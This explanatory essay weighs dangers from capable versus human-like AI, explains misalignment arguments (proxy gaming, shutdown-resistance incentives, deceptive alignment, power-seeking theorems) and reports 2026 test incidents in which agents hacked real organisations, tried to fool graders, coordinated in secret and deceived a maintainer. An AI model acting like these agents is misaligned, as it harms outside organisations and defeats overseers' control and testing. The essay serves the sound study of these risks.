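# The dangers of advanced AI and the dangers of human-like machines

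## What is the difference between advanced AI and a human-like machine?

Advanced AI is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds skilled people across many kinds of work, whether or not it resembles them. A human-like machine resembles people in manner, body, way of thinking or social role, either by design or as a result of its training. Advanced AI could pursue goals that nobody intended, help people cause mass harm, or let a small group take lasting power. People could trust human-like machines too much, grow attached to them, mistake them for people, or be replaced by them.

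Capability and human-likeness are separate properties, but they are easy to confuse because the best-known AI systems of 2026, chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are both very capable and strikingly human in manner. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) distinguishes "human-level" intelligence from "human-like" intelligence. It adds that a system might be human-like at one layer but not another, reaching the same judgments as a person through internal representations that are not human-like at all.

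### Four machines

A machine can have a good deal of skill, and even some breadth, without being human-like at all. The strongest chess programs beat every human player, but they can do nothing else, and they have no human manner because they produce only moves. AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes of proteins and other biological molecules, is also unlike a human but less narrow. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts it as general-purpose AI because researchers can adapt such models to related jobs, such as predicting how proteins interact.

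ELIZA, a program the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s, was human-like but not advanced. It picked keywords out of what a user typed and returned stock phrases, or the user's own words rearranged as a question. It could do almost nothing, but users still credited it with understanding.

Current chatbots are both advanced and human-like. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six International Mathematical Olympiad problems under competition-like conditions. Chatbots from the same companies speak in the first person, make jokes and apologise.

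The last machine is hypothetical. It would plan and act with great skill towards some goal, but would have no face, voice, conversation or human motive. The stock example is a machine told to make paperclips that turns everything within reach into them. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes paperclip-making as a common goal in depictions of AI takeover. If such a machine is possible, at least some of the danger from advanced AI does not depend on its resemblance to humans.

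### Turing's game

The idea of judging a machine by how well it passes for a person entered computing with Alan Turing. *Computing machinery and intelligence* (Turing, 1950) begins with a parlour game in which an interrogator puts questions to a man and a woman in a separate room, reads their typewritten answers and has to say which of them is the man. The man tries to make the interrogator choose wrongly. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. He proposed this question as a replacement for "Can machines think?", which he thought "too meaningless to deserve discussion".

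Turing chose typed conversation because it can touch on almost any field of human activity and leaves the body out. He saw little point in making a thinking machine more human by dressing it in artificial flesh. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) traces the use of language as a test of mind to Descartes, who held that using words appropriately across endlessly varied circumstances was the only reliable outward sign of thought.

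Turing also saw that a capable player could lose his game by failing to resemble what it was imitating. A man pretending to be a machine would fail at once, because he would be slow and inaccurate at arithmetic. Likewise, a machine might lose even though it did something that deserves to be called thinking "but which is very different from what a man does". Turing called this objection very strong, and answered only that it need not trouble anyone if a machine does play the game well. Success is therefore evidence of ability, but a machine may fail only because it is unlike a person.

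A capable machine can do better in the imitation game by appearing less capable. Turing expected a well-programmed machine to make deliberate arithmetic mistakes, because its accuracy would otherwise give it away. In one of his sample exchanges, the player pauses for about thirty seconds when asked to add 34957 to 70764, then gives an answer that is 100 too low. He predicted that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questions.

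### Four kinds of resemblance

Turing's players had to resemble people only in conversation, but a machine can be like a person in other ways. *How Tech Workers Contend with Hazards of Humanlikeness in Generative AI* (2025) calls "humanlikeness" a suitcase word, one that holds several meanings. At least four are worth separating, because a machine can be humanlike in any one of these senses without the others.

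The most visible human-like features are those of manner and appearance, such as a name, a voice, a face or emotional language. Adding them on purpose is called anthropomorphic design. Anthropomorphism is when a person attributes human qualities, such as feelings or intentions, to something that is not human. *Disambiguating Anthropomorphism and Anthropomimesis in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) applies this distinction between "features of the system itself" and "user responses", drawn from earlier work on chatbots, to robots, whose designers can copy human behaviour, human looks or the joints and muscles underneath. The two need not occur together. People see faces in clouds, for example, which nobody designed. *AI Automatons* (2025) points out that a system can also seem human without its maker intending it, simply because it uses language, which until recently only people did.

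Another kind is learned imitation of human thought. Engineers train a system on records of what people wrote or did, so that it produces what a person would have produced in the same situation. The system may resemble a person in how it works or only in its output, and the output alone is not enough to tell which. Freire and colleagues warn that human-like performance need not mean a human-like mind.

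A machine can also resemble people by taking over a human role, even if it doesn't act like a person. Software that decides on loan applications does a loan officer's job without having a face or a name. A companion chatbot, offered as a friend, partner or confidant, takes on a human role and also imitates how a person in that role behaves.

A machine would resemble a human most closely if it copied a human brain. A whole brain emulation is a computer simulation of a particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain would. No one has yet emulated a human brain. An emulation would work like a human brain, but it could run on a server with no voice or body, and a user might mistake it for an ordinary program.

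### Why the most capable systems are also human-like

Even if capability and resemblance to humans are separate, the most capable general systems of recent years have also been very good mimics of people because of how developers make them.

Developers first collect and clean an enormous quantity of text, most of it written by people. The next step is pre-training. The model, a large network of adjustable numbers, receives the start of a document and assigns a probability to each possible next fragment of text. The training procedure then adjusts the numbers to make the fragment the writer actually used a little more probable. It repeats this over billions or trillions of examples, which Bengio and colleagues say takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

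*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) describes mathematically how pre-training leads a model to imitate human dialogue. Given the conversation so far, c, a model with parameters θ assigns probability p_θ(u | c) to a possible next utterance u. Training reduces the divergence between this distribution and the one in the collected text. In the ideal limit of representative data and complete training, p_θ(u | c) approaches the actual distribution of what people say next in context c.

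The same objective also produces skill. Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, give the example of a text that opens with "What is 347 × 28?" and the start of a worked solution. A model has to do long multiplication to continue this text correctly, and it has to apply the rules of chess to continue a wide range of chess games. They then give a pre-trained model the start of a story in which Linda wants a reference from David, who is secretly after the same job, and the model continues the story with David writing a lukewarm reference. To continue that story well, a model has to keep track of what each character wants and knows. They call the characters that a model can simulate "personas", which include real people, fictional people and fictional robots.

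A pre-trained model is already close to being a chatbot. If an engineer formats the input as a dialogue between a user and an assistant, the model continues the assistant's lines, because that is the likely continuation of such a document. Post-training then adjusts those lines and trains the model, which can write in many voices, to answer in one consistent voice. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) lists the usual methods: further training on selected conversations, reinforcement learning from human feedback (people rate answers, and training makes the better-rated kind more frequent), and training against a written specification of how the assistant should behave. For mathematics and code, developers also reward answers that a program can check.

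On this account, developers don't have to make an AI human-like deliberately. *The persona selection model*, Anthropic's short companion to the longer post, states that human-like behaviour "appears to be the default" and that the company would not know how to train an assistant without it. The best evidence is behaviour that no developer would have asked for. One Claude model, while running a vending-machine business, told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 the opening words of a thought about hiding its secret goal, the model filled in "making paperclips". They find it extremely implausible that post-training had rewarded that goal. The model had more likely drawn on stories about AI, so a chatbot can pick up even the stock example of an inhuman machine by imitating human writing.

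It is unclear how much of chatbots' behaviour this account explains. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes it as a hypothesis, and chatbots make mistakes that few people would, such as stating that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Marks and colleagues attribute these mistakes to a model playing a human-like character badly. They may be right, but this explanation makes their theory hard to refute with odd behaviour alone.

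The link between skill and human likeness could also weaken. Training that rewards checkable answers does so whether or not a human would have reached them the same way, and Bengio and colleagues report that gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training. Anthropic counts this among its own doubts because the scale of post-training rose substantially during 2025 and it expects further increases, which may make the resulting systems less like personas. Human likeness seems to be a by-product of current training methods, and different methods could produce equal skill without it.

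### Sorting the dangers

Some of the dangers are much larger than others. A catastrophe is harm on the scale of a great war or a severe pandemic, from which humanity could recover. Writers on AI differ on how severe harm must be to count as a catastrophe. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Such a loss can occur even if people survive, for example under a permanent worldwide tyranny.

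Three routes to harm on this scale come up repeatedly. Misalignment occurs when an AI system pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. Misuse occurs when people deliberately use AI to cause harm. Concentration of power occurs when a small group gains control over others that nobody can check or reverse.

Bengio and colleagues divide the field a little differently:

- Malicious use takes in scams, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons.
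- Malfunctions run from plain unreliability to loss of control, in which systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it.
- Systemic risks follow from the widespread deployment of AI across society, and the report treats two, disruption of work and damage to human autonomy.

Misuse corresponds to malicious use, and misalignment belongs mostly under loss of control. Neither concentration of power nor human resemblance has its own chapter. The dangers of human resemblance appear in several places, with companion apps, for instance, covered under autonomy. Freire and colleagues list twenty-one concerns about anthropomorphism alone, in five groups: epistemic, affective, human agency, normative, and societal and institutional.

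Neither scheme shows which property of a machine a given danger depends on. Two thought experiments do this better. In the first, engineers remove a system's human resemblance but keep all its capability. In the second, they keep the resemblance but freeze the capability at its present level. A danger that remains only in the first case comes from capability, and one that remains only in the second comes from resemblance. If it remains in both, either property is enough to sustain it. If it remains in neither, it requires human resemblance together with abilities that machines do not yet have.

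The test can only be a thought experiment for now, since current training produces the two properties together. Language complicates it, because it is both a skill and a likeness. A chatbot stripped of its name, its voice and its "I" could still write a persuasive letter, but one stripped of all command of human language would also lose much of its capability. For some dangers, then, the answer depends on which of the four kinds of resemblance one imagines removing.

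## How could an AI system come to work against the people who built it?

In *Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) describes the danger of a highly capable system that actively works to gain and keep power over people who want it to stop. He contrasts this with a plane crash or a reactor meltdown, which does terrible damage but leaves wreckage that doesn't resist the people who clear it up. He has in mind systems that outperform the best humans at tasks such as research, strategy or persuasion, make and carry out plans, and accurately represent what power would let them do.

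The misalignment argument holds that developers could unintentionally build a system that works against them. They train it on a measurable stand-in for what they want, and a system optimised hard for that stand-in finds ways to score well without doing what they want. Even when the stand-in is accurate, the system may learn some other goal that earned just as much reward in training. A system can achieve most goals more easily if it keeps running, has plenty of resources and avoids correction. One capable enough to work this out may behave well while its developers can still correct it.

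### When the score differs from the aim

Nobody can write down everything they want from a machine as a formula, so developers reward something they can measure. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, doubts the argument as a whole but gives several examples of rewards that went wrong. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for leaving few dry tomatoes in view, and it learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering. Another agent was supposed to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, and its reward depended on the height of the red brick's bottom face. It learned to flip the red brick over instead, which also raised the bottom face. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, use the term "proxy gaming" for the extreme optimisation of a flawed objective.

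A small calculation shows how much value a developer can lose by relying on a flawed score. Suppose the developer picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 options. Each option's score is U = V + X, where V is its true value and X is an error. V and X are independent, and both follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

Variances of independent quantities add, so the score U has variance 2 and standard deviation √2, about 1.41. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 3.24 on average, so the winner's score is about 3.24 × 1.41, or 4.6. Value and error contribute equally to the spread of scores, so on average each accounts for half of any given score: E[V | U = u] = u/2. The winner's true value is therefore about 2.3.

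This is a good result for the developer, who could have reached only 3.24 by choosing directly for true value. But half of the winning score is error, and the error grows as the developer searches through more options. With a million options, the winner would score about 6.9 and be worth about 3.4.

The result is much worse if the error has heavy tails, meaning that extreme errors are far more common than under a normal distribution. Suppose V stays the same but X follows a Cauchy distribution, which is heavy-tailed. The largest of 1,000 such errors is typically in the hundreds, while nearly all the true values still lie between −3 and 3. The winner is then almost always the option with the largest error. Because that error is unrelated to the option's true value, the winner's true value averages about zero, the same as that of an option picked at random.

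*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general result about selecting for high scores when each score is the true value plus some error. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. If the error is independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected true value of options scoring at or above a threshold falls back to the average for all options as the threshold rises. If the error has light enough tails and true value has no upper limit, the expected true value instead rises without limit.

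Kwa and colleagues also examine a common safeguard. Developers who train a language model on human ratings usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, as measured by KL divergence. If the reward is heavy-tailed, a model can get a very high average reward with almost no drift, because it needs to produce an extremely high-scoring output only very rarely. It is less clear whether training would find such a solution. When Kwa and colleagues looked at two open reward models (models that predict how people would rate an answer), the rewards appeared to be light-tailed. They also think the independence assumption probably fails in practice.

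In this example, the worst case is a wasted search, since the winner is no worse than average. Real harm requires a score that omits something people care about, which the system can sacrifice to raise the score. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a system that has to cure cancer as quickly as possible and induces tumours in every living person, because that allows the fastest trials. Thorstad put this case to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, which refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is decent evidence that a language model can infer what an instruction leaves unsaid, but much weaker evidence about how a model would act after heavy training on a flawed reward, since a model can describe good conduct without following it.

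### The right score and the wrong goal

A system can also learn the wrong goal from a good reward, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. Thorstad recounts an experiment in which Langosco di Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to open chests with keys. The agent also learned to value collecting keys, and in places with many keys it gathered them and ignored the chests. Another agent learned to harvest trees where they were abundant, then chopped as fast as it could in new surroundings until it had deforested the area.

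An AI system can come to work against its builders because training rewards the system's behaviour without determining which internal goal produces it. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, distinguishes the function that training rewards from any function that the system learns to optimise internally. Two internal goals that lead to the same actions in every training situation earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't favour the intended one. A system's goals might also change later as it adapts to a changing environment, a process Hendrycks and colleagues call goal drift.

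Thorstad replies that the agents in these experiments were very simple. Any current language model can explain why hoarding keys is a mistake, and training on a wider range of situations leaves fewer in which the learned goal differs from the intended one. He also thinks the argument often assumes that a future AI would be clever enough to overpower humanity but too foolish to understand the reasons against doing so.

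Broad training probably makes crude failures like the key-hoarding less likely. It helps less with situations that developers can't safely include in training, such as a real opportunity to escape their control. The wise-fool objection also addresses only understanding, and a system could fully understand why something is wrong yet have no motive to avoid it. Thorstad accepts that understanding and motivation are separate, but he says that proponents have to argue for a severe lack of moral motivation, not just assume it.

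### Why staying switched on helps with almost any goal

An unintended goal might be harmless if people could always switch the system off. Omohundro (2008) argued that even a chess-playing robot would, without special precautions, resist shutdown, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) argues that a robot whose goal is good chess should try to stay on because it can't play chess when it is off. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) points out that money would help the robot too, because it could buy chess books and hire tutors.

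An agent pursues instrumental goals because they help it achieve other goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the general idea, known as the instrumental convergence thesis, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). It holds that achieving certain instrumental goals would raise an agent's chance of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, so these goals are "likely to be pursued by a broad spectrum of situated intelligent agents". Bostrom lists five: self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, better cognition, better technology and more resources.

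The reasoning about shutdown takes only a line of algebra. An agent gains value V if it finishes a task. With probability q someone will interrupt it first, and then it gains nothing, but it can prevent the interruption at a cost c. If it takes the risk, it can expect (1 − q)V. If it prevents the interruption, it gets V − c. Prevention is better when V − c > (1 − q)V, which simplifies to

qV > c.

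An agent with a task worth 100 and a 5 per cent chance of being interrupted would do better to prevent the interruption if it gives up less than 5 in value by doing so. The incentive grows with the value of the task and the chance of interruption.

One remedy is to give the agent a value S even when someone interrupts it. The condition then becomes q(V − S) > c, and the incentive to resist disappears when S equals V. If S is larger than V, however, the agent has a reason to provoke an interruption. Developers could also try to raise c, which covers everything the agent would give up by resisting, including anything else it values. An agent that cares about obeying people therefore has a high c even if resisting is technically easy. Much of the dispute over this argument is about how high c would be.

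### Good behaviour under observation

Developers who see a system misbehave can retrain it so that it no longer pursues its old goal. A system with an unintended goal might therefore have the best chance of achieving it by behaving as its developers want during training and testing, then pursuing the goal once they can no longer stop it. Writers on AI safety call this deceptive alignment.

Deceptive alignment would make ordinary testing much less informative. Suppose inspectors think a system is equally likely to be aligned or deceptive. An aligned system would pass their test 99 per cent of the time, and a deceptive one, which is trying to pass, would do so 98 per cent of the time. A pass would raise the probability that the system is aligned from 50 to only about 50.3 per cent. Inspectors would need tests that the system can't recognise as tests, or a way to examine how it reaches its decisions.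 Thorstad concedes that even current models are still hard to interpret.

This hypothesis assumes a lot, though. The system must have a goal that extends beyond the current test, know enough about its situation to see that behaving well now will serve that goal later, and be skilled enough to keep up the act. A system can be misaligned without hiding anything from its developers, as a tomato-watering agent with a bucket on its head is.

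The hypothesis also assumes that the system has a reason to protect its present goal. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* denies that instrumental rationality requires this. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, is sceptical of most of Bostrom's list but agrees with him on this point. In his simplest case, an agent will later choose between two outcomes, A and B, and can first adopt new desires that would make it choose A. Keeping its present desires makes no difference if it already prefers A, and gets it the outcome it wants if it prefers B.

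### Does the argument treat machines like people?

The misalignment argument does not require malice, whereas robots in films usually turn on their makers because they hate them or resent serving them. The comparison between qV and c is the same for a chess program as for a person, and a system can make it without fear of death, anger or any experience at all. People who expect resentment will also look for the wrong warning signs, because a deceptively aligned system could always be polite.

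Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, thinks the argument itself anthropomorphizes machines. He and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that animals have a survival instinct because they evolved, and that machines, which did not evolve, have neither that instinct nor the urge to dominate that comes with it. The usual reply is that Omohundro's robot has no survival instinct either, and stays on because it can't play chess when it is off.

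That reply is good, but it depends on the robot having a goal and planning around it. As Gallow observes, plenty of technology performs tasks without wanting anything, except loosely and metaphorically, and it is fair to ask why smarter technology should be different. Proponents need some reason to expect that capable systems will pursue goals consistently across many situations. Commercial pressure is a partial reason, because companies want agents that can complete long tasks with little supervision. But it does not show that the resulting systems will have one stable aim that overrides everything else they learned.

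Bostrom also warns against anthropomorphism. In his view, a system of any intelligence could have almost any final goal, so nobody should expect a very intelligent machine to share human values. He accuses people who expect such a machine to be decent of projecting human nature onto it, and LeCun makes the same criticism of people who expect machines to want power.

### The power-seeking theorem

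In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to settle part of this dispute mathematically, without assuming that an AI system has instincts. They use a standard model from reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding outcomes. The model has a finite set of states, actions that lead from one state to another, and a reward function that assigns a number to each state. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible over time.

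They define the power of a state s as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here R(s) is the reward for being in state s, V*(s, γ) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from s, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. E is the average over many possible reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the state the agent is already in, and the fraction keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

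If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a permanently shut-down agent has a power of 1/2, the average reward of the one state it can be in. An agent that can settle in either of two states has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such rewards.

The theorem about behaviour works by counting. In a simple case, an agent can end up in state A, in state B or shut down, and it can reach A and B only by staying on. The rewards 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to these outcomes in six orders. Shutdown gets the highest reward in two of them, so staying on is optimal in the other four. If a running agent could reach 100 final states, shutdown would be best in only 1 in 101 arrangements.

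Turner and colleagues prove that the pattern holds more generally. Roughly, if the futures available after one action include a copy of those available after another, at least as many rearrangements of any reward function favour the first action as favour the second. In Pac-Man, for example, death leads to a single "game over" state and survival leads to thousands of others. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most of them are nothing like the game's real score.

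The proof covers optimal policies in finite environments, but real systems are rarely optimal and usually see only part of their surroundings. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the result beyond optimal policies to a wide range of decision procedures that can be redirected from one outcome to another by changing a parameter.

The theorem has other limits. "Most" counts every rearrangement of the rewards equally, although developers are far more likely to choose some than others. The theorem also deals only with keeping options open. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others.

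### From keeping options open to taking power

Thorstad thinks the theorem falls further short of showing that a catastrophe is likely than proponents admit. He separates three claims that are easy to confuse: that power would help with many goals, that many agents will in fact pursue it, and that many agents will pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. The argument for existential catastrophe needs the third. He writes that money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. In the algebra above, these other values make c very large.

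Gallow makes a similar point about effort. A billion pounds would be useful to most people, but few try to become billionaires, because the attempt would take too much time and probably fail. Some of Bostrom's defenders answer that such efforts would have only small downsides for a superintelligent system. Gallow replies that a downside is whatever an agent doesn't want, so calling the downsides small already assumes something about the agent's desires. He is right about moral downsides. But the defenders are partly right too, because greater ability does reduce the time a task takes and the chance of failure for almost any agent.

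Thorstad also objects to counting states. Suppose engineers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave, and where it only counts sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Either developers have an easy way to make a dangerous system harmless, or a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are much alike and treat them as one. In the second case, the number of states is a poor guide to what an agent will do, including whether it will avoid shutdown. This seems to be a serious problem for the theorem as a way to predict behaviour. It doesn't affect the simpler inequality, which depends on what one particular agent values and not on the number of states.

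Thorstad also objects that an agent acts on the values it has, regardless of what the rearranged versions would favour. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and listing more crimes he might commit against her doesn't make him any more likely to have turned out a criminal. Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this. They acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. If so, the theorem can't replace evidence about which goals training produces.

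Gallow is more generous to Bostrom but still finds little support for his argument. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks what it would be rational for her to choose. He finds that she would be biased towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping her present desires, and towards choices that lead to more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, better cognition, new technology or resources.

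The preference for later choices is close to what Turner and colleagues proved. In Gallow's example, Sia can take today's prize and end the game, or wait for tomorrow's. She will probably wait, because one of the many later prizes is likely to suit her better than the first. Gallow doubts that this preference threatens people. A world without humans might offer Sia fewer choices, since other decision-makers tend to force more decisions on her. A bias can also be real but tiny. Someone who picks a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, though both are very unlikely.

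The risk also depends heavily on how large the goal is. If Sia's only aim is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, hoarding resources or redesigning her own mind would only slow her down. If she wants to calculate as many digits of π as possible, she can always use another computer, and people who might switch her off remain an obstacle as long as they can do so. The misalignment argument is strongest for open-ended goals like this, in a system with few other values to restrain it.

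## What have AI systems done beyond their instructions?

Between April and July 2026, AI agents under test broke into the systems of several real organisations that nobody had chosen as targets. An agent is an AI system that takes many steps towards a goal, usually with software tools. The companies and the government institute running the tests had switched off some of the usual safeguards because they were measuring how well the agents could hack.

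Such an incident has at least three possible explanations. The agents may have learned a goal that nobody intended, as the misalignment argument predicts. They may have faithfully pursued a badly specified task. Or the people in charge may have made a mistake in the set-up. More than one explanation can apply to the same incident.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The agents that attacked it were taking an OpenAI test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must retrieve a secret string, the "flag", by exploiting a specific flaw in a program. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone without internet access.

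*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened next. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

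ExploitGym estimates that nobody can exploit 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs through the intended flaw, which would make many of the tasks impossible. On 8 July, an agent that had concluded its own task was impossible left a request for help in a software store that all the agents shared. Other agents found the request and replied. By 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

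Within hours of the first message, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But some had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that an automated grader would also check how they had obtained each flag. They spent the next few days looking for ways to fool the grader. On 10 July one of them found Hugging Face login credentials exposed online, and by the following afternoon hundreds of agents were trying to get further into the company's servers.

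OpenAI's version of the test never ran the check that the agents were trying to defeat. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) concludes that the agents did all this "for no improvement on evaluation score".

Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion three days later. OpenAI didn't connect its own agents to the attack until 20 July. By then the agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

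### What were the agents trying to do?

Wijk and colleagues used an AI tool to classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. About 60 per cent seemed to be trying mainly to understand the grader. In total, 97 showed interest in the grader, 89 in finding solutions or other agents' attempts, and 21 in helping the group, with some agents counted in more than one category. A Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's own account took a similar view, and Fortune (2026) quoted him as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

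These figures are rough. The investigators had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. That model had taken part in the attack, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. The investigators didn't catch it lying, but they were not confident that they would have. A more basic problem is that a model's written reasoning may leave out whatever drives its behaviour.

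If the figures are roughly right, they fit a badly specified task better than a wish to do damage. But each agent was instructed to use only the intended flaw, and the agents took other routes to get a passing score, much as the tomato-watering agent used its bucket.

Ignorance can't explain the attack either, since agents often wrote that it was outside their task. One gave these reasons for carrying on: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues searched the transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which did alert one.

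Some of the agents' behaviour doesn't fit with simply pursuing a score either. Agents on the message board recruited others to run experiments that would probably ruin the volunteers' own tasks but give the group information about the grader. One agent hesitated because it still had a very large budget, then concluded, "Sacrifice rational." Many volunteers had less to lose than this suggests, because they thought the grader would already disqualify them for having seen the flag. Even so, an agent that cared only about its own score would have had little reason to help.

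OpenAI attributes the behaviour to agents adopting goals from one another. It trains some models to work in teams and believes the unauthorised communication grew out of that training. In one case, an agent had held back from running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated the message as permission. This looks more like a useful habit applied in the wrong place than a hidden plan. Other agents refused to take part, which is also evidence against a single settled goal.

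The tendency to break rules seems to have existed before the test. OpenAI found that unauthorised communication and attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training had reinforced the probing. But the set-up also had a large effect. When OpenAI later tested a model with the instructions and surrounding software it uses for ChatGPT, the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100.

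### Was it an ordinary security failure?

A sceptic could describe all this as bad security. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points to gaps in monitoring and to warning signs that OpenAI missed.

OpenAI had plenty of warning. Agents first left messages for one another on 12 May, during training, and an internal team noticed such activity later that month. On 4 July the agents' traffic crashed the shared software store. The security team rebuilt it and unintentionally erased the messages. The leaders handling the problem did not know that a message board existed. OpenAI then restarted its tests, and the agents had a new board by 8 July. The company had not extended its monitoring of models' reasoning to these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

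These mistakes let the agents get so far, but they don't explain why the agents tried. Better security would have limited the harm without removing the agents' tendency to try. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

### Claude and the real internet

Human error played a larger part in the incidents at Anthropic. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes six of these runs, about one in 23,500, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems.

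The testers had asked Claude to break into fictional companies' machines and find a flag. They told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside partner had left the machines online. Claude therefore did roughly what the testers had asked, but to the wrong targets. Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools.

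The models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose web address matched the name of a fictional target. In all four runs it recognised that the system was real, and it carried on. It obtained credentials and reached a database of several hundred rows.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on a public software registry, and 15 real systems ran it. The model had written that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026.
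- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It later worked out that the target was real and stopped.

A false belief is a good excuse only if the model would have given it up when the evidence changed. The transcripts alone can't show whether it would have, because a model that is honestly mistaken and one that adopts whatever belief lets it continue could write much the same thing.

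A month later, Anthropic moved some way towards the less charitable reading. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. The company is now rerunning the models with details of the environment changed and examining their internal states. These tests could show whether a model stops when given stronger evidence that its target is real.

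### Tests with deliberate internet access

The *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, says that its testers deliberately gave agents access to the open internet and disabled some safety filters. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that in 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

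Dunton (2026) reports in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* that, in one case, agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake online identities to press its maintainer to approve the code. The attempts failed, and the AI Security Institute knows of no real-world harm, according to the technical paper that Willison (2026) quotes.

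The task was still badly set in one respect, because AISI had not explicitly told the agents what they were prohibited from doing online, Out-Law reports. But a human tester with the same brief would probably have known not to invent people to deceive a stranger. If a system needs an explicit rule against this, its developers have not yet taught it a limit that most people take for granted.

AISI's rate of about 8 per cent is far higher than Anthropic's, but the two are not comparable because the tasks differed and AISI's agents had internet access in every run.

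Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion before OpenAI had traced it to its own agents, and AISI, which has no model to sell, then reported similar behaviour. Out-Law also mentions commentators who wondered whether the earlier incidents were a publicity stunt by the developers, but that is hard to reconcile with this order of events.

### Cheating in training and the pauses that followed

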